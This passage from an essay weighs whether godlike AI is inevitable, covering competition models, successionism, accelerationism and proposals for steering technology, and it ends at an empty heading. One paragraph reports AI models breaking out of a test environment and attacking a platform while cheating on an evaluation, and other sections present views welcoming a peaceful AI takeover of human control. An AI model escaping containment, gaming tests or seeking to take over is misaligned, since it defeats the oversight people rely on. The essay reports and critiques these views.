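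The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that such cases are the normal pattern in science and that it is discoveries made only once that need explaining. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. People who argue for inevitability tend to forget the second condition, although funders and governments can give or withhold attention. Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and they note that OpenAI trained the model only two years later. But Nvidia's revenue reflects what its customers chose to buy, so the date depended on their choices as well as on physics.

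Lists of multiple discoveries also have a built-in gap. Historians can list the inventions that several people made, but nobody can list the ones that no one made. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a model in 1963 that helps to show why this matters. Imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up and grab one at random. The expected number of apples with exactly k hands on them is approximately:

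1000 × e⁻¹/k!

In this model, about 184 apples have two hands on them, 61 have three and 15 have four. That is close to Merton's collection of 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. But the model also has 368 apples with one hand on them and 368 with none. If discovery works anything like this, multiple discoveries will be common even while more than a third of the available discoveries go unmade.

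A defender can reply that the missed apples stay on the tree. If a new group of 1,000 people reached up just as blindly in each generation, only about seven apples would remain untouched after five generations. This supports the claim that most things will be invented eventually, but it gives much less support to the claim that a particular thing will be invented soon.

The timing of inventions is strong evidence that individual inventors are often replaceable. If Bell had not applied for a telephone patent in February 1876, Gray would probably have introduced the telephone at about the same time. However, inventors like these often read the same journals, bought the same components and chased the same customers, so their inventions were not independent tests of whether a technology was inevitable. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly notes that Edison had 23 predecessors with incandescent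 bulbs, but concedes that convincing proof would require running history more than once.

Isolated civilisations come closest to such a rerun, and their technology developed at very different rates. People in Mesopotamia were writing more than 2,000 years before anyone in Mesoamerica. Mesoamericans put wheels on small figurines but never built carts, perhaps because they had no animals to pull them. By 1519 the Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of these.

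Multiple invention is even weaker evidence of the form a technology will take. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter lists Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, who both patented integrated circuits in 1959. Kilby's prototype was a sliver of germanium with fine wires joining its parts, while Noyce proposed printing the connections onto silicon, and the industry followed Noyce. The integrated circuit was coming either way, but its form was still open, and the same may be true of a godlike intelligence.

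### Competition as a filter

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is weaker than the claim in the Mechanize essay. It covers "important basic capabilities" rather than particular inventions. He argues that progress elsewhere makes a neglected technology easier and easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture could be false, he says, if a capability is too difficult for people ever to reach, or if people never develop the one technology that would provide it, even though research in general continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence while the rest of science carried on would be an example of the second.

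Bostrom also allows that a rerun of history might have had no Industrial Revolution, and that there may be points at which technology could go either way. His conjecture therefore can't support Barnett and colleagues' claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever people choose now.

Vinge relied on competition to explain why somebody would build whatever became possible. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, explains more fully how that competition works. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in February 2025, he recalled an old argument against determinism, that technology merely opens a door. He replied that military and economic competition "forces us through" it.

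His mechanism is a kind of selection that works at several levels. Locally, people can build whatever they like, but their way of life needs resources to spread, so it has to compete in trade and, sooner or later, against neighbours with armies. Once one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose ground. Just as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash, governments and firms imagine losing and change course beforehand.

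Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers suppressed firearms for roughly two centuries, though historians dispute how thoroughly. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships that could bombard the shore, and within about fifteen years Japan had a new government determined to learn all it could from Western industry. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the sea had given Japan a freedom to suppress firearms that it would never have had on the Asian steppe.

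Competition creates this pressure only when somebody adopts the technology first and gains a real advantage from it, rivals are within reach of one another, and no agreement or authority can hold them back. Dafoe accepts this. He says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, and that a globally coordinated humanity could limit its use of AI to what was safe.

Some statistical evidence suggests that the pressure to compete varies. Research summarised by PoliSciData found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among states, and that changes in the distribution of power come before changes in adoption. The pressure might therefore be weaker if only two countries are serious contenders in AI, though two rivals that fear each other can still race hard, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

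Dafoe also argues that AI breakthroughs have a natural time window. Key ideas behind neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, so their success could hardly have come earlier. It was also unlikely to come much later, because any doctoral student can experiment once computing is cheap. This account of the past is plausible, but it applies less well to systems that only the richest companies can afford to train, since students cannot experiment with those.

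None of this supports the Mechanize essay's optimism. Competition favours whatever helps a group win, which can be bad for the group's own members. Farming spread, for example, yet Dafoe cites evidence that it left the typical person less healthy over a long stretch of history.

### "Someone else will build it"

Arguments from competition usually end with the claim that if one developer holds back, another will go ahead. A simple calculation shows when this is right. Suppose that n developers are trying to build a superintelligence, and that each has the same probability p of succeeding in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that they all fail in a year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

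1 − (1 − p)^n

Over t years the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^(nt), and the average wait in years is 1 divided by the yearly chance. Nobody knows the true value of p. At an illustrative 5%, the results are:

| Number of developers | Chance within one year | Chance within ten years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 20 years |
| 2 | 10% | 64% | 10.3 years |
| 9 | 37% | 99.0% | 2.7 years |
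| 10 | 40% | 99.4% | 2.5 years |

If one of ten developers drops out, the average wait grows by about eleven weeks, so that developer could fairly say its restraint would change almost nothing. When there are only two developers, one dropping out adds nearly ten years. Whether hastening the technology or waiting for others is "the only real choice", as Barnett and colleagues put it, therefore depends on how many other developers there are.

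The calculation also wrongly assumes that the developers are independent. They all need advanced chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments cut off this supply for the whole ten years, and that nobody can succeed without it. The ten-year chance then falls to about 70% for ten developers and 45% for two. Even a thousand developers could not raise it above 70%. Any other shared obstacle limits the chance in the same way, including the possibility that present methods can't produce a superintelligence. But an embargo would give everyone a strong reason to find a way round it, so the limit might not last the decade.

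Developers also react to one another. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of going ahead with powerful AI when it trusts its rivals to hold back, and a 10% chance when it thinks they are racing. With two developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead within ten years is 18% with trust and 88% in a race. With ten developers, it is 63% even with trust. To keep it down to 10%, each of the ten would need a yearly chance of only about 0.1%. Partial restraint can therefore achieve much less among ten developers than among two.

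Fernando Borretti, who disputes that superintelligence is inevitable, thinks the race to build it has very few competitors. In *On Inevitability* (2026), he counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and two countries, the United States and China. He points out that advancing the frontier even slightly costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the few people able to do it keep moving between companies. He asks how something so centralized can be inevitable.

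His count seems too low for this purpose. Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies also train large models, and over ten years a company two years behind still matters. Newcomers can also join as the cost of matching an older model falls. But he is right that the number isn't in the hundreds. The ten-year chance in the table rises from 64% with two developers to over 99% with ten, so whether "inevitable" is a fair word can depend on who counts as a developer.

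### Detours and delays

A critic of the Mechanize essay objects that a few people at a few moments have had enormous influence over history. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw warnings of five incoming American missiles, correctly judged them false, and did not report an attack. The critic concludes that history is too sensitive to such moments for its possible paths to converge. But Petrov's decision may have affected whether civilisation survived to develop anything, and Bostrom's conjecture already applies only if research continues. Refuting convergence would require a small event that permanently closed off an important technology in a world that kept inventing.

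The same critic makes a better point about printing. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had less effect in China because the script needed thousands of characters. Much the same invention therefore had very different consequences in two societies. Another writer replied that the paths eventually converged, since computers now set Chinese type with ease. That is true, but it took most of a thousand years, and many generations lived with the difference.

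Keller, who writes on Substack, objects from a position closer to Mechanize's. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts technological determinism, roughly the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes it. Rice, for example, needs shared irrigation and so favours larger groups, while wheat suits family farms. But Keller points out that although water flows downhill, plenty of it is nowhere near the bottom of the sea. Some is in mountain lakes, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Likewise, the Amish still live as they choose, despite modern incentives to live differently.

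This shows that a community can refuse a technology for a very long time, but not that refusal works when a single builder can affect everybody. The Amish can do without cars because their neighbours' cars mostly don't affect them, whereas a superintelligence built by someone else might affect them a great deal.

Keller's other example does not have this problem. Britain was bound to lose its empire because distant territories cost too much to govern. The United States broke away quickly, Canada and Australia separated gradually, and India's independence came with millions of people displaced and hundreds of thousands dead. All four became independent, but how they did so still affects their politics and borders. So even if full automation is certain, people may have a lot of choice about how it happens.

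Keller also draws a much darker forecast from determinism than Barnett and colleagues do. Governments that depend on oil or minerals for revenue tend to focus on controlling the resource rather than treating their citizens well. If machines did all the valuable work, every government might be in that position. Barnett and colleagues argue at length that incentives determine the course of history, but say very little about what incentive anyone would have to share the abundance.

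Borretti objects that calling something "inevitable" confuses whether it will arrive eventually with whether it will arrive soon. He suggests saying "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, and asking for evidence for that number. He compares going from "eventually" to "today" to arguing that because everyone dies someday, one might as well die now. He also notes that the trends that supposedly lead to superintelligence could equally lead to enhanced humans or uploaded minds. Both criticisms apply to Barnett and colleagues, whose essay gives no date.

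His answer to the economic argument is weaker. He says that humans would lose control of a superintelligence and so would not receive the gains from it, which leaves developers nothing to compete for. But developers act on what they expect to gain, so a company that wrongly believed it could control a superintelligence would have the same reason to build one as a company that was right.

He has a similar answer to the fear that China will build one if America doesn't. If Americans can understand that it would be a catastrophe, he says, so can the Chinese, and both would rather survive. This argument works if the two governments agree about the danger. If one thinks the risk is 50% and the other thinks it is 1%, they have different incentives, and even two governments that agree may each doubt that the other has stopped.

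Both sides of this dispute cite nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues stress that many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread, while Borretti stresses that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland wanted them but never got them. Both are right, since nobody prevented the invention but diplomacy helped limit the number of owners to nine. Whether that is encouraging depends on how many superintelligences it would take to do serious damage. If one is enough, a treaty that worked only as well as the nuclear ones would come too late to prevent it.

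### When belief does the work

Some critics argue that people make AI inevitable by saying that it is. The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* calls it curious that people who claim to be sure of AI's triumph work so hard to impose it. Its examples include Ohio State University, which has mandated AI use as part of a fluency programme, and Purdue University, which requires AI competency for graduation. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" because it relieves its believers of responsibility. Dotson (2015) traces citizens' belief that certain technologies are unavoidable to the constraints and experiences of their daily lives.

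The university mandates are good evidence that institutions sometimes push a technology ahead of demand, but many students use AI without being told to, so the mandates are weak evidence that demand would otherwise be missing. The belief probably matters more among developers. Borretti describes executives who reason that superintelligence is coming soon anyway, so they should build it first and build it well. In the example with two developers, the belief that a rival was racing raised the ten-year chance from 18% to 88%, with the same technology in both cases.

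Some people say that talk of inevitability robs citizens of their agency. Dafoe replies that anyone who wants to shape history needs a realistic idea of what is possible, or they will waste their effort where the system will fully counteract it. That is sound advice about obstacles that exist whatever people think of them. But part of the pressure in a race consists of what each side expects the other to do, so that part depends on what people believe.

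A bank run works in the same way. Each depositor withdraws money because they expect the others to do so. They may be right about the others, yet the bank may fail only because they all act on that expectation. Weizenbaum's remedy, which The Convivial Society endorses, is courage, but a depositor who is alone in leaving their money in the bank loses it. Deposit insurance works better because it changes what all the depositors expect at once. AI developers would need something similar, such as a reliable way to check that their rivals had stopped.

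## The case for welcoming a godlike intelligence

Many of the people building AI want a godlike intelligence. Competition might force it on people who don't, but the reasons for wanting it would still apply if everyone were free to refuse. Some expect it to cure diseases and make everyone richer. Others believe that artificial minds could be worth more than human ones and should eventually take over. A movement called effective accelerationism claims that physics favours ever greater intelligence, and that people should help it grow. If humanity died out, the hope for cures and wealth would have failed completely, but the outcome could still be a success under the other two views.

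### Cures and abundance

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a detailed case for the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. The copies have no bodies, but they can order materials, control laboratory robots and tell people which experiments to run. This comes close to what Heylighen meant by omniscience, though Amodei would not call it a god and thinks it dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms".

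Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives perhaps half of all progress in biology. He thinks a shortage of talent limits the pace, because the same few researchers make these discoveries repeatedly and many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. If AI made such discoveries ten times as frequent, 50 to 100 years of progress would fit into 5 to 10. Amodei expects this to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cure most mental illness, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

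AI can speed up biomedical research only so much, because cells and patients respond at their own pace. If waiting for them takes 30% of the time behind a discovery, and AI makes everything else a hundred times faster, the work still takes 30.7% as long as before, a speedup of only about 3.3 times. A tenfold speedup would be possible only if waiting took up no more than about 9% of the original time. Amodei accepts that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", but he answers that most big discoveries don't depend on one another, so scientists could run many slow experiments side by side. That would produce more discoveries a year even if each took nearly as long as it does now. It would help much less with a drug that needs a long series of experiments, each building on the last.

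Some of Amodei's forecasts also go beyond the trends he cites. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, but at that rate they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. Life expectancy doubled in the twentieth century mostly because more children survived, and slowing ageing is a different task. Amodei concedes this and says he used no rigorous method to draw up his list, but even half of it would be among the greatest achievements in history.

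Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, extends the argument from medicine to almost everything. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, partly because robots could run the mines and factories that produce more robots. He says that with both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He describes the industry as building "a brain for the world" that everyone could use. But he says developers must first be able to guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, and superintelligence must then become cheap and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

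The first condition is far from met. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Altman as saying in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that superintelligence would be "hugely positive". That same month, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at a technology consultancy, pointed out that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI could shut them down. This is some comfort, but not the guarantee that Altman asks for. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Altman of trying to convince people that everything will be fine when by default it won't be.

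People might also get many of the cures without building anything godlike. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, and it can't hack a network or run a company. Amodei calls it a narrow tool, but he treats it as a first sign of what broader systems could do. He wants AI to go beyond analysing data and do nearly all of biologists' work in designing experiments and inventing new ways to measure things.

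He has a point, because AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. Few problems in biology have data like that. But a system that could plan experiments would not also have to surpass everyone at hacking, propaganda and military strategy. A system can be far more capable than AlphaFold without being a superintelligence, and the argument from benefits supports building only what the benefits require. Anyone who wants to build something more capable has to show that more limited systems could not find the remaining cures, or that too many people would die before they did.

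Kurzweil wants people to have godlike powers themselves instead of depending on a machine that has them. In 2005 he predicted that AI would reach the human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045. He expects microscopic devices to connect the brain to far larger artificial networks. He wrote that evolution moves towards God, though it never gets there, because it produces ever greater knowledge, creativity, beauty and love, qualities that religions ascribe to God without limit.

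A merger would ease the worry that superintelligence might leave people behind, but the artificial part of the merged mind would grow faster than the biological part. If the two started out equal and the artificial part doubled in capacity every year while the brain stayed the same, the artificial part would have over 99.9% of the capacity after ten years. Kurzweil expects the artificial part to predominate and sees no loss in this if the person changes gradually, but by that stage it is hard to distinguish enhancing people from replacing them.

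### Worthy successors

Successionists say openly that it would be acceptable, or even good, for artificial minds to replace humans as the leading form of intelligence. Their case starts from the attractive idea that minds matter because of what they think and feel, whatever their species. If a wise and happy civilisation lived on another planet, its destruction would be a tragedy even if no human ever heard of it. Humanity also won't keep its present form forever. In a million years our biological descendants might be as different from us as we are from *Homo erectus*, and few people find that upsetting. Successionists ask why it should matter if our descendants are artificial instead.

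The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that future robots would be humanity's offspring, inheriting its culture and knowledge while their human parents gradually faded away. He thought that only a pattern of information had to survive, both for humanity and for individuals. In one of his thought experiments, a robot surgeon scans a conscious patient's brain layer by layer, replaces each layer with a computer simulation, and lets the patient check that nothing feels different. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient continues in a new body.

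Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, sets fewer conditions. He argues that no authority can speak for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power. He concludes that succession to AI is coming and that people can choose to be proud of it. He sees this succession as part of a larger transition from living things that reproduce without knowing how they work to minds designed by people and later by machines. Most of all, he wants this growth in understanding and design to continue. He also wants people to teach AI systems good values, much as they teach children, without trying to dictate the whole future.

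On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, Daniel Faggella asks researchers and policy leaders how to define and create a "worthy successor". Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* describes this as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly cede control to it. Faggella wants the successor to be conscious as well as intelligent, and to keep expanding its own powers. His guests include sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Terrence Deacon, who called AI a "deep fake of intelligence".

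Faggella's requirement of consciousness is sensible, but nobody knows how to check for it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, so running the right computations may not be enough. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path, though more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. Many philosophers disagree. A language model trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. Moravec's surgeon doesn't help either, because a simulated patient would report feeling fine whether or not it was conscious. If Seth is right, artificial minds could fill the galaxy with science and music with nobody there to enjoy it. Faggella's standard therefore counts against handing over power soon, since people might be unable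 to reverse a mistake.

Growth in capability is a much worse guide to value. A successor could be conscious and miserable. It could also use its growing powers for something no human would care about, unless greater intelligence reliably brings better values.

The comparison with children also leaves out that parents normally die of old age, and that anyone who would be proud of a brilliant child could still object to being killed by one. Samuel quotes a simple humanist reply: "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" Sutton answers that most people have never had much influence over the world's future, and he has questioned why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. But people with little influence can still have a lot to lose.

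### Barnett on peaceful takeover

Critics suspected the founders of Mechanize of holding successionist views without admitting it. The founders' essay did not explain what people would do in a fully automated economy. In an online exchange in 2025, one critic said the essay's moral argument sounded like "misleading PR" and claimed that at least one founder saw the demise of humans as "not a big deal".

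Matthew Barnett, one of the three founders, replied on his own behalf, quoting his 2023 comment that "A peaceful AI takeover would be good, IMO." He called it morally bad for AI systems to take power by force, but thought the result would "likely be morally good, or at least morally neutral" if humans "willingly transfer power to AIs through legal and economic processes". He hoped his work would help bring about a peaceful takeover.

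One reason Barnett gave for hurrying was that medical breakthroughs could save billions of lives. He thought a violent takeover was possible but unlikely enough to be worth risking. Another participant asked about AI systems that legally bought up farmland until people could no longer provide for themselves. Barnett said it would be bad if a large fraction of humanity became destitute and died, but he expected automation to create so much wealth that people could live on investments, welfare, charity, help from relatives, or jobs for which customers prefer a human.

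Barnett therefore accepts the end of human control but not the killing of humans, and his critics sometimes treat the two as the same. His defence depends on people handing over power willingly, which fits badly with the Mechanize essay, where he and his co-founders wrote that people have no real choice about full automation. He could reply that some changes are both voluntary and unstoppable. Millions of people moved from villages to cities because they preferred to, and probably nobody could have prevented it. But people who moved to cities could later change how the cities were run, while people who regretted a complete transfer of power to AI might have no way to take it back.

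### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, bases its case on thermodynamics rather than on anyone's welfare. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the pseudonymous "Beff Jezos" (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and "bayeslord", claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do useful work, and converts it into entropy. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. On this account, evolution is a special case of this process, intelligence speeds it up, and capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. The movement aims to follow "the will of the universe" and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life.

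They take the physics from Jeremy England. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider matter that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside force drives it, much as sunlight drives the chemistry of a pond. Their starting point is a result by the physicist Gavin Crooks, which compares a process with the same process running in reverse:

P(reverse)/P(forward) = e^(−ΔS)

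ΔS is the entropy that the process adds to its surroundings by releasing heat, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If ΔS is 10, the reverse process is about 22,000 times less likely than the forward one. A billiard ball that rolls to a stop adds roughly 10²⁰ units, which is why nobody sees heat from the table set the ball rolling again.

Perunov and colleagues use this to compare two outcomes, A and B, that could develop from the same starting state. With some approximations, they obtain:

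ln(P_A/P_B) = ln(Ω_A/Ω_B) + ln(R_A/R_B) + (Ψ_A − Ψ_B) − (Φ_A − Φ_B)

P is the probability of reaching the outcome in a given time. Ω measures how many microscopic arrangements count as that outcome, and R is the probability of going back from it to the start. Ψ is the average entropy that the process releases as heat on the way, and Φ corrects for variation between paths. If outcomes A and B are identical except that A releases 5 more units of entropy, A is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. England calls this tendency toward outcomes that release more heat dissipative adaptation.

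Real outcomes rarely differ only in how much heat they release. Suppose that R is e⁸ times smaller for A than for B, perhaps because A can form only through many difficult steps. Then A is about 20 times less likely than B, even though it releases more heat. The terms are also connected, because Crooks's result implies that a process that releases a lot of heat is hard to reverse. A large Ψ may therefore mean only that A is hard to leave.

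Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, reports a referee's similar objection that a path that absorbs energy is more likely than its own reversal but may be less likely than a completely different path. Marsh calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" and cites a later simulation by England and others that ended in states less able to absorb work than earlier states. Perunov and colleagues had themselves noted that working out the reversal probabilities takes so much information that one "may as well run a fully-detailed microscopic simulation". They still argued for a general tendency by comparing outcomes of equal size that are equally easy to reach.

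*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* shows another problem with applying the theory to the whole universe. The theory requires an outside force, and as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe drives it. The theory can apply to the Earth, but the Earth turns sunlight into heat whether or not anything lives on it. Mercury has no life, yet it receives about as much sunlight in total as the Earth because it is closer to the Sun, though smaller. A forest absorbs more light than pale sand, but bare black rock does too.

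If success meant producing entropy, black holes would be far more successful than living things. Supermassive black holes have roughly 10²⁵ times as much entropy as all the stars. The essayist calculates that dropping nutrients into a typical black hole would produce more entropy than feeding them to bacteria. England's work may help explain how life starts under the right conditions, but it does not predict that intelligence will keep growing.

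### From natural to good

Even if physics did predict endless growth in intelligence, it would not follow that people should help. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that facts about what happens do not by themselves imply what ought to happen. Infant death was natural for most of history, and parents were right to fight it. One reader of the e/acc notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients feed younger living things.

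A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* reports that accelerationists answer this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. This reply addresses whether anyone can prevent the outcome instead of whether the outcome is good. It also implies that the movement is unnecessary, since the outcome would happen without it.

Jezos and bayeslord's better reply is that the process has good results. They point out that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had been afraid of evolving into something else. They also expect conscious beings to outcompete "zombies", intelligent beings without experience. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says that Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would have less value. Many people would agree, but that view is about the value of minds and has nothing to do with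 entropy.

The reply also depends on the assumption that consciousness helps conscious beings compete. That looks doubtful, since chess programs already beat every human player, apparently without experiencing anything. The argument from ancestry also suffers from survivorship bias, because humans naturally approve of the process that produced them, while most species that ever lived are extinct.

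The notes contain one serious argument that doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Jezos and bayeslord say that nobody understands a complex society well enough to control it from the top, so it is better to let people try many things and keep what works. They cite Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster in a population whose members vary more in fitness. In biology, fitness means success in reproducing, so the theorem doesn't establish what is worth having. But the practical advice is often good, and a fair warning against heavy regulation of technologies that nobody understands yet. Like Heylighen's trial and error, though, it works only if people can survive the mistakes, so it would apply to a superintelligence only if its makers could still correct it after switching it on.

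## The case for steering technology instead

Steering means deliberately changing which technologies arrive, in what order, how fast, in what form or under whose control. Its supporters want to make sure people can still correct the mistakes they make with technology. Most of them accept that superintelligence is probably possible and that companies and governments have strong reasons to build it, but they think a lot is still undecided.

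### What people can still choose

The order in which technologies arrive depends partly on what people pay for. For decades solar power was too expensive to compete with coal, and governments worried about the climate subsidised renewable energy until it could compete. Luke Drago, who co-founded an AI company, uses renewables as an example in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the Mechanize essay. He exaggerates their share of electricity production, which he puts at close to half. It was about a third worldwide in 2024. But the subsidies almost certainly made solar panels cheap sooner than the market would have on its own.

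Governments can also change how fast technology develops. The United States paid for the 1969 Moon landing because it was competing with the Soviet Union. No ordinary customer would have paid for it. The Apollo programme gave makers of integrated circuits a steady early market.

Leaded petrol shows that people can change a technology's form. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking, but the lead poisoned people. Governments banned leaded petrol country by country, ending with Algeria in 2021, and people kept driving.

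CERN, the physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web, gave up its rights to the software in 1993 so that anyone could use it. A web owned by one company might have worked much the same but given its users far less control.

Of these examples, only the bans on leaded gasoline restricted a technology, and refiners had other ways to prevent engine knock. Barnett and colleagues could say that this supports their point about substitutes. Preventing a valuable technology is much harder than promoting one, which is clearly possible. Most proposals for AI involve some of both.

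### Protection before danger

Bostrom proposed the best-known principle for choosing the order in which to develop technologies in a 2002 paper on existential risks. His principle, which he called differential technological development, is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. For example, if tiny self-copying machines could become weapons, he wanted defences in place before many powers could attack with them.

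An example shows why the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall pace. Suppose a new weapon will exist in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, and each unprotected year carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe during the gap is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Postponing both by a decade doesn't change that risk, because the gap is still five years. Halving the speed of all research raises it to about 40%, because the weapon then arrives in year 20 and the defence in year 30. Bringing the defence forward by three years and holding the weapon back by two closes the gap.

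The principle is harder to apply when one invention can be used for both attack and defence. Drago says cyberattack tools don't have to come before cyberdefence tools, since "you do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields". But a program that finds security holes helps whoever runs it, so controlling who gets it first matters more than the order in which tools are developed.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed the idea in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He called his version defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in answer to e/acc. He shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but wants to favour technologies that make defending easier than attacking. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. Another is Community Notes, a system on the social network X that shows a correction when users who normally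 disagree rate it helpful.

Buterin chose these examples partly because nobody has to be in charge of them. He thinks people stay free more easily where defence is easy, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep its independence. d/acc is therefore the least threatening of the proposals, but it is also one of the less complete. Air filters would help against a virus someone designed with AI, but nobody has an equivalent for a superintelligence that can look for weaknesses in every defence at once.

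### Tools in place of agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, wants instead to change the kind of AI that developers build. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. In "Keep the Future Human" (2025), he separates three properties: intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold is highly intelligent about proteins but is neither general nor autonomous. He thinks the danger comes from combining all three in one system, and he favors powerful tools that lack at least one of them.

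He would rely on chips for enforcement. The largest AI systems need huge amounts of computing, and few companies make the hardware, so governments could measure the computing each system uses and cap it. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties and apply lighter rules to those who avoid the combination, which would give companies a financial reason to prefer tools.

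Barnett and colleagues reply that a machine that does the whole job will always beat one that helps a person do it. Drago answers that people threatened with replacement will pay a lot for tools that keep them employable. He thinks this market has to develop soon, because people who have already lost their jobs can't buy much. He also points out that very few people can advance AI, citing Meta's reported offer of over a billion dollars to one researcher. If they are that scarce, their choice of what to build matters.

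Drago is right about the researchers, but his market argument assumes the wrong customer. Employers usually decide whether to buy a tool for a worker or a replacement, and they would choose the replacement if it cost less. Aguirre's liability rule deals with this better because it changes the price. Its weakness is that autonomy is easy to add later. Someone can take a model that only answers questions, give it a goal, and write a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out each one.

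### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

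These conditions would shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to persuade a company to stop, to the company, which would have to persuade scientists and the public before it started. But the statement is a few lines long and doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus existed or how much support counts as strong. Scientific consensus may also be very hard to reach, since scientists would have to agree about a machine that nobody had yet tested. Signatories can reasonably reply that being unable to tell in advance whether a machine is safe is a reason not to build it.

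The institute also commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in late September and early October 2025. It found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either until it had been shown to be safe and controllable or permanently. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% figure combines people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban, which makes the number larger and hides their disagreement.

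Other surveys found similar attitudes using different questions. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up. The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on AI, asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned.

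This is good evidence that Americans are uneasy and don't want a race, but much weaker evidence for any particular policy. Respondents didn't have to weigh safety against waiting longer for cures, or say whether they would accept a new authority that could shut down a laboratory in another country. Americans are also only about 4% of the people a superintelligence would affect.

### Amodei's speed limit

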